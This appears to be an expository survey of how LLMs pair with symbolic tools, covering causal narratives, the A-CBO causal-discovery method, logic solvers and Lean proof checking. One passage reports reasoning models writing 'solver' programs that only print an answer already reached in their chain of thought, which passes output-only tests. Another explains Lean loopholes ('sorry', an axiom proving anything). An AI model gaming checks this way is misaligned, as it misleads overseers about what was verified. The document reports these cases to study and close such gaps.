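The same conflict between names and facts arises when a model reads a story. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, had language models write roughly 2,500 short narratives from known causal chains. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes her happier, which improves her thinking. The models then had to say whether one event in a story caused another, directly or indirectly. Graduate students who checked 150 narratives recovered the right chain more than 98% of the time.

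In the main results, GPT-4o answered well when a story told events in causal order, but much worse when the story began with the final effect and worked backwards. It tended to treat whichever event came first as the cause. It also did badly when the story contradicted what it had learned in training, for example by having a stressful job lead to happiness.

Accuracy rose sharply when Yamin and colleagues asked the model only to write down the story's causal graph, and had a program follow the arrows to get the answer. They repeated the experiment with causal relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web:

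| Story | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Graph, read by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, fits stored knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, fits stored knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The model must have been able to identify the causal relations in the stories, or its graphs would have been wrong. But when the researchers gave it both its own graph and the original story, the benefit for stories told backwards disappeared. They suggest that writing the graph forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again leads it to use the shortcut again.

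The experiment does not quite establish this, because the successful method both removed the story and used a program for the final step. Giving the model only the graph and letting it answer would show which change mattered.

Some of the "wrong" direct answers are also defensible. In one story assembled from real sentences, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and accidents are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The program links fatigue to injury because both sentences mention accidents, but a careful reader might notice that they refer to different accidents.

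Models newer than GPT-4o still have trouble relying on the given text. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages, one for each level of causal question. It includes only cause-effect pairs that three strong models judged to have no inherent causal link, so a model has to rely on the passage. GPT-5 scored 93.0% on finding causes, 82.2% on interventions and 72.1% on counterfactuals, and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost the same pattern.

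Li and colleagues found that errors at the higher levels came mainly from answers that departed from the passage. But part of the fall may simply be because the answer to the first kind of question is an event stated in the text, while the other two kinds require an inference.

### The argument that similar graphs defeat a language model

In the narrative study, the text stated the causes. Causal discovery is harder because it requires working out the causal graph from statistical evidence. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* argues that the usual ways of training and prompting LLMs cannot do this reliably. Its main test is Corr2Cause, in which a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independences.

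The argument treats the model as a scoring rule. The rule turns a question and a candidate answer into a list of features, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If two candidates have nearly identical features, their scores must be close:

difference in scores ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how far the two candidates are from being identical. When B and κ are both 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows up to 0.02. A question about d variables contains roughly d² statements, but only a few of them distinguish one graph from a similar one. In the paper, δ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/d², and the largest possible difference shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

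The inequality is correct, but it depends on the strong assumption of lazy training, in which fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the features stay fixed. The paper acknowledges that a network can escape the limit by learning new features, and does not show that fine-tuned LLMs fail to do so. The bound also limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so the right answer could still score slightly higher every time. The argument would also imply that an LLM cannot detect one changed word in a long document, which LLMs do routinely.

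The paper's leading example does not help its case, because it assumes a better method could separate two graphs that correlations cannot distinguish. The graphs are a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, which are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences. Corr2Cause does not require separating them either. It counts a claim as true only if the claim holds in every graph that fits the evidence, so the right answer is the same whichever graph produced the correlations.

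### How A-CBO chooses its questions

The paper's proposed solution, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), takes the choice between graphs away from the LLM. It works as follows:

1. The LLM reads the question and proposes several candidate graphs. Each starts with the same probability.
2. For every pair of variables, a program works out what each candidate predicts would happen to the second variable if someone set the first. It picks the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.
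3. The LLM answers that one question, for example "Does C change under do(A)?", three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 1 − η, and of each graph that did not by η, where η is the assumed error rate. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. The process repeats until one graph passes 99% or 20 rounds are over.

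Suppose the candidates are A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C, and η is 0.1. Setting A changes C only in the first graph. If the LLM says that setting A does not change C, the probabilities become 1/19, 9/19 and 9/19. The next question is whether setting B changes C, which it does in the first two graphs. If the LLM answers yes, the probability of the fork A ← B → C rises to 81/99, or about 82%, and the other two are each about 9%.

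A second theorem states that A-CBO finds the true graph among n candidates within this number of rounds, rounded up:

T = log n / log((1 − η)/η)

with a probability of at least 1 − nηᵀ. It assumes that the true graph is among the candidates, that some intervention distinguishes it from each of the others, and that the LLM answers correctly more than half the time.

The formula's number of rounds is too optimistic. With the paper's settings of eight candidates and η = 0.1, it gives one round, with a guaranteed success rate of only 20%. A single yes-or-no answer cannot normally pick out one graph from eight, but the proof treats every question as if it separated the true graph from all its rivals at once. In the experiments, most models took 8 to 12 rounds.

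The assumption about the LLM's answers is a bigger problem. A real experiment produces new information, but here nobody sets A or measures C. The LLM has only the original list of correlations, and when two graphs are Markov equivalent, that list does not determine what would happen under do(A). Because the variables are just called A, B and C, the LLM cannot use background knowledge either. Its answer is a guess, and asking three times will not help if it makes the same guess each time.

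### What A-CBO achieved

Even so, A-CBO raised scores a great deal. On Corr2Cause problems with up to six variables, the reasoning model GLM-5.1 had an F1 score of 34.2 when asked directly and 93.2 with A-CBO, slightly above the 92.0 of a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples. (F1 combines the share of true claims a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.) A-CBO raised the score of LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning from 26.8 to 72.6.

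The researchers also built an extended test with 7 to 24 variables. A-CBO with GLM-5.1 averaged 83.2% or 86.0% accuracy, depending on the table in the paper, compared with 52.2% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. On the largest graphs, the scores were 79.8% and 35.1%. But RoBERTa-Large has only 355 million parameters, so this mostly compares a large reasoning model with a very small one. GLM-5.1 scored 62.4% when asked directly, so A-CBO improved its accuracy by about 21 points.

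That gain may come partly from extra computing, since A-CBO can ask the LLM up to 60 questions about a single claim. The paper does not compare A-CBO with taking the most common of 60 direct answers. A comparison with the PC algorithm, a standard program that builds a graph from independences, would also be useful. Every Corr2Cause question lists all the independences, so such a program could do most of the task without an LLM.

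The labels in the extended test are also in doubt. The paper describes them as all negative, which would let a program that always answered no score 100%, but its dataset statistics list 16% to 46% of the claims as positive. And both tests use the same six kinds of claim, so good results on one are weak evidence that the method would work on questions from another source.

Experiments that actually set A and measured C would supply the information the LLM lacks, and A-CBO's program for choosing the next question could then choose the next experiment. LeGIT, a 2025 system that the paper discusses, is closer to this. Its LLM suggests where to intervene, based on background knowledge about the variables, and a separate algorithm learns the graph from the resulting data.

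## Translating problems for a logic solver

In translate-and-solve systems, the LLM only formalises the logic problem, and a solver works out the answer. This is similar to how the best method in the narrative study handled stories. If the solver reports an error, the LLM revises its translation and tries again.

### From a sentence to a solution

In a Zebra puzzle, a list of clues determines who lives in which house and what each person eats, drinks or owns. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, put a small one in their prompt as a worked example. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). The program treats every name, lunch and colour as a variable whose value is a house number, and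 each clue becomes a constraint:

| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The people who like red and yellow are neighbours | abs(red − yellow) = 1 |
| The spaghetti eater likes yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| The pizza eater and the person who likes red are neighbours | abs(pizza − red) = 1 |
| Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| The spaghetti eater is Eric | spaghetti = Eric |

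Further constraints state that no two names, lunches or colours share a house.

The solver looks for house numbers that satisfy every constraint. Eric, spaghetti and yellow share a house, and Peter lives directly to its left, so that shared house must be 2 or 3. If it were house 2, red would be in house 1 or 3. Either way, the pizza eater would have to live in house 2, which already has spaghetti, so the solver goes back and tries house 3. Red must then be in house 2 and pizza in house 1, which leaves one solution: Arnold (pizza, white), Peter (grilled cheese, red) and Eric (spaghetti, yellow).

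The table gives the clues in cleaned-up English. The original wording of the last clue is "The person who loves the spaghetti eater is Eric", which literally means that Eric loves the person who eats spaghetti. The LLM has to work out the intended meaning of such a sentence, and the solver cannot check whether it did so correctly.

A program with a syntax error won't run, and the LLM gets the error message back. Some systems also look for errors in programs that do run. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, use the fact that a Zebra puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver finds none, the LLM has to loosen a constraint, and if it finds several, the LLM has to reread the clues for something it missed. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, ran the solver twice on each true-or-false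 question, once with the statement and once with its negation. If the facts settle the question, only one version is consistent with them, so two identical results mean the translation is wrong. A mistranslation can still pass all these checks.

LLMs do much better with a logic solver when they can revise the programs they write for it. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) tested five LLMs on puzzles, planning and logic questions. The LLMs averaged 51.3% on their own, 54.6% when a solver ran their first program, and 78.0% when they could revise it. On the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants, revision cut the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other mistakes.

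### PAL, Logic-LM and LINC

PAL, one of three systems from 2023 that established the approach, had an LLM write a Python program for a maths problem and ran the program to get the answer. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, it scored 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4o later scored 94.6% on the same test by reasoning in words, but 87.7% when He and Wang had it write Python, so newer models gain little from a solver on simple arithmetic.

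Logic-LM translated problems for several kinds of solver and introduced using error messages to repair the translations. LINC translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", and used a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion followed. According to *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025), both reported substantial improvements over prompting an LLM alone.

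Logic-LM's results with newer models are mixed. Skaisgiris and colleagues adapted it to ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 Zebra puzzles. Logic-LM raised one version of Qwen3-30B's score from 70.9% to 83.0% but lowered another's from 54.2% to 31.1%.

### Large searches and unstated knowledge

He and Wang compared the two approaches on several kinds of problem using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Their best prompts asked for declarative code, which states the conditions a solution must meet and leaves the solver to find one. The solver results below are for Python, except those on EntailmentBank, which are for the logic language Prolog.

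| Test | Chain of thought | Solver, no worked example | Solver, one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 26.5% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K with large numbers | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | not reported |

A Zebra puzzle with six houses and six features has (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. A solver rules out many at once whenever a partial arrangement breaks a constraint, and it can undo a choice without losing track of anything else. An LLM that reasons in words has to write out each attempt and keep track of which conclusions depended on it. He and Wang observed that GPT-4o tended to apply rules to the clues instead of using trial and error. Applying rules fails once the clues no longer determine the next step.

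Large searches can still be hard with a solver. With Python, GPT-4o solved all the puzzles with two houses and two features but only 12.5% of those with six of each. Its success with Prolog dropped more sharply, from at least 65% of the puzzles at every size with up to 8 million arrangements to none at any size with more than 190 million. Translation errors would cause a more gradual decline, so the programs probably ran out of time because they checked complete arrangements one at a time. The LLM therefore also has to state the constraints in a form that lets the solver apply them before an arrangement is complete.

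EntailmentBank has the opposite difficulty. Its questions require an LLM to derive a scientific statement from facts in ordinary English, and the search is short. Suppose the facts are that plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air and that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas, and the conclusion is that plants reduce the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. A reader supplies the missing rule that absorbing a gas leaves less of it behind, but the solver's proof fails unless the LLM writes that rule down.

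The size of the gap on EntailmentBank is less certain, because the Prolog prompt contained no worked example. Adding one raised GPT-4o's Prolog score on hard Zebra puzzles from 15.0% to 44.0%, and might have helped on EntailmentBank too. But Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*. In their system, the LLM chooses which type of solver a problem needs, and GPT-4o chose correctly 98% of the time. Using the solver raised GPT-4o's overall score from 75.1% to 92.1%, but lowered its score from 76.0% to 69.1% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts partly wrote by hand.

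### Whether the advantage survives reasoning models

Reasoning models can carry out much longer searches in words than GPT-4o can. McGinness and Baumgartner tested three of them on the hardest setting of PrOntoQA, which generates true-or-false questions about chains of simple rules. In this setting, the rules contradict reality and some are irrelevant. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 100% with some prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 97%. Three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters scored between 98.3% and 100% when they translated the questions for the solver Z3.

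The researchers estimated the computing cost from the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and the total number of tokens in the prompt and reply:

arithmetic operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Phi-4 with Z3: 2 × 14 billion × 1,899 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³

DeepSeek-R1: 2 × 37 billion × 1,928 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴

Phi-4 therefore needed a little over a third of the computation, and the small model that needed the least used less than a fifth. Z3 added under half a second of ordinary processor time per question. But Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 processed almost the same number of tokens, so the reduction came from using a smaller model. The main comparison doesn't include the small models without Z3, so it doesn't show how much of their success was due to the solver. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can calculate the computation used by o3 or Gemini, because the companies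 don't publish the number of parameters.

Small models do not always benefit from solvers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.7% by answering directly and 8.0% with solvers, mainly because it failed to write valid input. After further training on GPT-4o's translations, it reached 41.0% with solvers, still below its direct score. McGinness and Baumgartner made translation easier by asking for a simple standard format, which an ordinary program then converted into Z3's language.

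Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, provide a harder test with newer models. Their 329 problems ask for an object such as a graph or a schedule that meets certain conditions, or for a correct statement that none exists. They ran twelve models with and without access to Python and several solvers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Without tools | With Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
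| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Even GPT-5.5 gained 14 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, and it ran without extended reasoning, so running code seems to make up for some of the reasoning a model doesn't do in words. But tools made some models worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8% on an easier set of problems.

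The prompt named the available solvers, but the models could decide whether to use one. Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44% of its Python calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly used Z3 and another solver, PySAT. The two Claude models more often wrote loops that tried the possibilities, in 54% of Opus's calls and 60% of Sonnet's. The gains therefore come from running code in general, and the solvers account for only part of them.

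In software verification, one kind of symbolic help became redundant as the models improved. To prove that a program with a loop is correct, a verifier usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x starts at 1 and y at an unknown value. While x is at most 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The verifier must prove that y is below 10 when the loop ends. A simple program that tries comparisons between variables and constants finds the invariant x ≥ 1, which is true but too weak. An LLM can suggest "x = 1 or x + y = 11", which is enough. When the loop ends, x is above 10, so x + y must be 11 and y must be 0 or less.

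Pirzada and colleagues measured how many more of 499 problems each model solved when the simple program supplied such comparisons. The net gain was 36 problems for Llama-3.1-8B, 22 for Qwen2.5-7B, 15 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-OSS-120B, which could find the same comparisons itself. The guarantee still came from the verifier, which checked every answer, including those from GPT-OSS-120B.

### Models that solve the puzzle before translating it

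A reasoning model asked to translate a problem for a solver may also try to solve it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open reasoning models at scheduling problems, Zebra puzzles and block-stacking plans. The models were told to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of the attempts, the model still tried out or eliminated possible values in its chain of thought, and this used 24% of all reasoning tokens.

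Most of the programs worked out the answer again from scratch, so the effort spent solving the problem in the chain of thought was wasted. About 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. In the extreme case, the program only prints the answer the model has already reached, and the solver guarantees nothing. The usual test checks only the output, so all 26 such programs whose printed answer was right passed it. When the model had reached a wrong answer in its chain of thought, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently.

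Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the values in each problem, such as the times when people were free, with placeholders that the program filled in when it ran. This reduced the behaviour by 97% without lowering accuracy. The models could evidently translate the problems without solving them first, so a system that hides the values could avoid much of the reasoning and prevent the program from copying an answer.

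### How the choice of formal language matters

Many everyday rules have exceptions, and some formal languages handle them much better than others. Answer set programming (ASP), the language in Ishay and Lee's title, can state that birds fly unless they are penguins:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement that follows. Given only that Tweety is a bird, an ASP solver cannot derive that Tweety is a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, the solver no longer draws that conclusion. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. When exceptions conflict, a program can have several consistent sets of conclusions, called stable models, and the solver can list them all.

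Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic and other kinds of mathematics. An SMT solver such as Z3 searches for values that make every formula true. A conclusion follows if no such values make it false, so adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose the formulas state only that birds fly unless they are penguins and that Tweety is a bird. The solver cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety could be a penguin. In simple cases, the translation can include a formula that makes nothing a penguin unless the facts imply it, but the LLM has to identify that this is necessary.

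Ishay and Lee compared ASP and SMT on MultiLogicNMR, a set of questions about rules with exceptions. When a conclusion had to hold in every stable model, the five LLMs averaged 92.9% with ASP and 35.8% with SMT, where guessing would score about 33%. They scored 59.0% without a solver, so using SMT lowered their accuracy. The SMT system answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the questions, although this was correct for only about a third of them.

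SMT did better on puzzles that involve no exceptions. On 100 of the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles, it scored 84.0% and ASP scored 75.2%. Ishay and Lee think LLMs have seen more Z3 code than ASP code in training. ASP's score rose to 88.5% when the prompt included a short guide to its syntax, but they gave SMT no guide, so this doesn't show that ASP is the better language for puzzles.

Notation can matter even when the logic is the same. Beiser and colleagues had seven LLMs translate problems into four formal languages. They separated two causes of failure:

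overall accuracy = share of programs that run × share of those that give the right answer

Two of the languages were notations for first-order logic that used the same theorem prover. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33.2% with one and 15.8% with the other. The best language also varied between models. Llama-8B averaged 54.9% with one of the first-order notations but 6.8% with ASP, mostly because it was better at writing the first-order notation. Stronger models had little room to improve on these tests, since DeepSeek-V3 scored up to 99.8% with chain of thought alone.

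### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a solver and plain reasoning should use the same LLM for both. Skaisgiris and colleagues report that Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic with their solver, while o3-mini had solved 91.7% without one. They have no score for Devstral without the solver because of a technical error.

Models with and without a solver also need similar amounts of computing for a fair comparison, including enough tokens to reason. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited plain models to 4,096 tokens of output. On its own, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B solved only 35.5% of the puzzles, half as many as the version without extended reasoning, and none of the larger ones. It almost certainly ran out of tokens. The solver runs had the same limit according to the paper's text, but not according to its appendix. One result suggests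 that they did. With the solver, GPT-OSS-20B solved 33.5% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, but 94.2% of a set of even larger puzzles with a limit of about 30,000 tokens.

Ishay and Lee provide a much cleaner comparison. On 20 puzzles with 12 houses and 12 features, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all of them with an ASP solver and none without it, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle in both cases. Few other results show so directly that the solver itself accounts for the improvement.

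How researchers count missing answers can also change the result. McGinness and Baumgartner's scores of 100% for o3 cover only 289 of the 300 questions with one prompt and 123 with another, because of technical errors and limited resources. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 2% and 8% on PrOntoQA when it answered directly, though guessing would give 50%. The marking program probably failed to read most of these answers, so comparing them with the model's 97.6% with a solver greatly overstates the improvement. Beiser and colleagues' overall accuracy avoids this problem for solver-based answers by counting every program that doesn't run as a wrong answer.

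The choice of problems often favours the solver. PrOntoQA's questions are generated from formal rules, so translating them mostly means reversing the process that generated them, and McGinness and Baumgartner call them toy examples. Skaisgiris and colleagues gave their LLMs a ready-made function for each type of clue. Pati and colleagues dropped any problem their solver could not finish within an hour, and kept a problem only if at least one leading model failed it. If those models had no tools at that stage, this selection would also exaggerate the benefit of tools.

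Xu and colleagues included one task that did not start out as a logic problem, matching patients to clinical trials. The solver raised GPT-4o's score on this task from 78.0% to 82.3%. The gain was larger on ProofWriter, where a program generates the questions from rules, with the score rising from 60.3% to 94.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 68.0% on the clinical task with the solver and 79.7% when it reasoned through a symbolic version of the problem without the solver.

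## AI-written proofs checked by computer

A logic solver has to find the answer itself, so it can fail when the search is too large. A proof assistant has an easier task because it only checks a proof written by a person or a language model. The strongest evidence for pairing neural networks with symbolic programs comes from having language models write proofs for proof assistants to check. In 2026, language models wrote computer-checked proofs of open conjectures, of a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and of security properties of open-source software.

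### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, as in this small example:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2 × k. The second line proves this by using n as k and citing Nat.two_mul, a theorem in Lean's library which states that 2 × n = n + n. The ".symm" swaps the two sides to give n + n = 2 × n. If k were n + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof, because the library theorem does not show that n + n = 2 × (n + 1).

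An LLM can write a proof by any method, but a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of LLMs, because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense".

Leonardo de Moura created both Lean and the solver Z3. According to Lean (2026), the project's own account of its history, Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of software defects, but a minor edit to the code could break its proofs about whole programs. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automated search with proofs that people write. Z3 can solve a Zebra puzzle from the clues alone, but Lean can do very little with only a hard conjecture, because its automated tools handle mostly routine steps. However,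 Lean can express far more mathematics than Z3, and its library has over 270,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors. Lean also checks the steps the model wrote, whereas DoVerifier ignores the model's derivation and searches for its own.

### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) alternated between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine derived everything it could from a diagram. If the theorem was not among the results, the language model added an element to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine ran again. Later that year, AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand beforehand.

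By 2026, LLMs were proving conjectures that had no known proof. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how long a wave can stay sharply focused. A model at OpenAI proved it in every dimension on 18 October and put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result a week later. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

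Other projects translated existing human proofs. One was the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, to which about 100 mathematicians contributed. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The staff gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the work had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

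The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Axiom proved a new result that let it prove the theorem a different way. The flawed argument had been in the literature for forty years, so a checker can catch errors that expert readers miss.

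### Turning software tests into proofs

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. It can find crashes but cannot show that none are possible. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem therefore had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already fuzzes, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports.

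A program first converts an existing fuzz test into a formal statement that the test causes no memory error on any input up to 64 MB. Claude then writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. If Rocq rejects a step, Claude has to revise it. If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, but the attempt to find one can lead Claude to the bug. Claude can then fix the code and prove the statement for the repaired version. The Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

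The proofs cover compiled RISC-V instructions, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The whole project produced about 180 million lines, which is too much for anyone to read, but people don't have to read the proofs because a computer checks them.

The guarantee is narrow, though. A calendar library that gave the wrong date for Christmas would pass as long as it didn't crash, and so would a library with a bug in a function that the fuzz test never calls. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to the published standard for its data format, which is a stronger property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Tolmach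 and Klaus work for a company that sells this expertise, but the calendar example supports their argument.

### What exact marking adds to evaluation

Sun and colleagues found that LLMs often accept bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Lean's kernel, by contrast, rejects a proof that is circular or lacks an essential step, even when the theorem is true. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question on CLadder, but Lean requires a complete proof. The model may use surface patterns to find that proof, but it still has to produce every step the kernel needs to check it.

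There are loopholes, but a program can detect them. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it lets them add axioms. In 2019, before anyone had a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the theorem in Lean and openly used this axiom to skip proofs:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

A model allowed to use an axiom asserting that every proposition is true could "prove" that 0 = 1, so graders must check which axioms a model's proof uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* checked ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 and found only Lean's three standard axioms and, in the main files, no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof).

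An accepted proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show how the model found the proof. A model that had memorised a proof from Lean's library would also pass, so contamination remains a problem for tests built from known theorems. Open conjectures avoid this problem because there is no proof to memorise. But successes on open conjectures are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of the problems it tried.

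To compare models, evaluators must also give them the same formal statement of each problem, since one version may be easier to prove than another. Joseph Myers, who was planning to write Lean versions of olympiad problems, made this point in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) and said he knew of no plan for a single standard set.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. In other words, however large a number N we choose, there is such a p above it. Here are a correct formal version and a faulty one:

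Correct: ∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

Faulty: ∀ N, ∃ p, p > N → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

The faulty version replaces the first "and" with "if … then". It requires p and p + 2 to be prime only if p is greater than N, so p = 0 always satisfies it. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and the result would be what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target".

Mistakes like this are a practical concern. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's 372 results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that a Meta paper from May 2026 claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks but was "riddled with errors". Since Lean rejects invalid proofs, many of those errors were presumably in the statements and definitions. The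 column also reports that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work.

Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all of Axiom's 43.1 million lines and read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. Those definitions must be checked carefully because they cover eighteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one family's definition accidentally included every group, the classification would be trivially true.

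Readers also have to check which claims the formal proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers also claim there are infinitely many such spaces. The proof of one counterexample does not establish that.

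A proof can also be correct and relevant without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written paper in his field explained routine set-up at length and buried the main idea. He writes that the accompanying Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

### Who gets the credit

Belle and Marcus count AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as successes of neuro-symbolic AI. This is hard to dispute, because AlphaGeometry cannot derive anything without its deduction engine and AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. The newer results are harder to classify. A rival view is that large neural networks have learned to prove theorems by themselves and use Lean afterwards to check the proofs.

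The order of events supports the rival view. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) that the local smoothing proof of 18 October was in ordinary language and the Lean version came later. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order for the August results, where a model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalised them. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes an earlier proof, which outside mathematicians checked, by a general-purpose reasoning model with no special system for searching through proof strategies.

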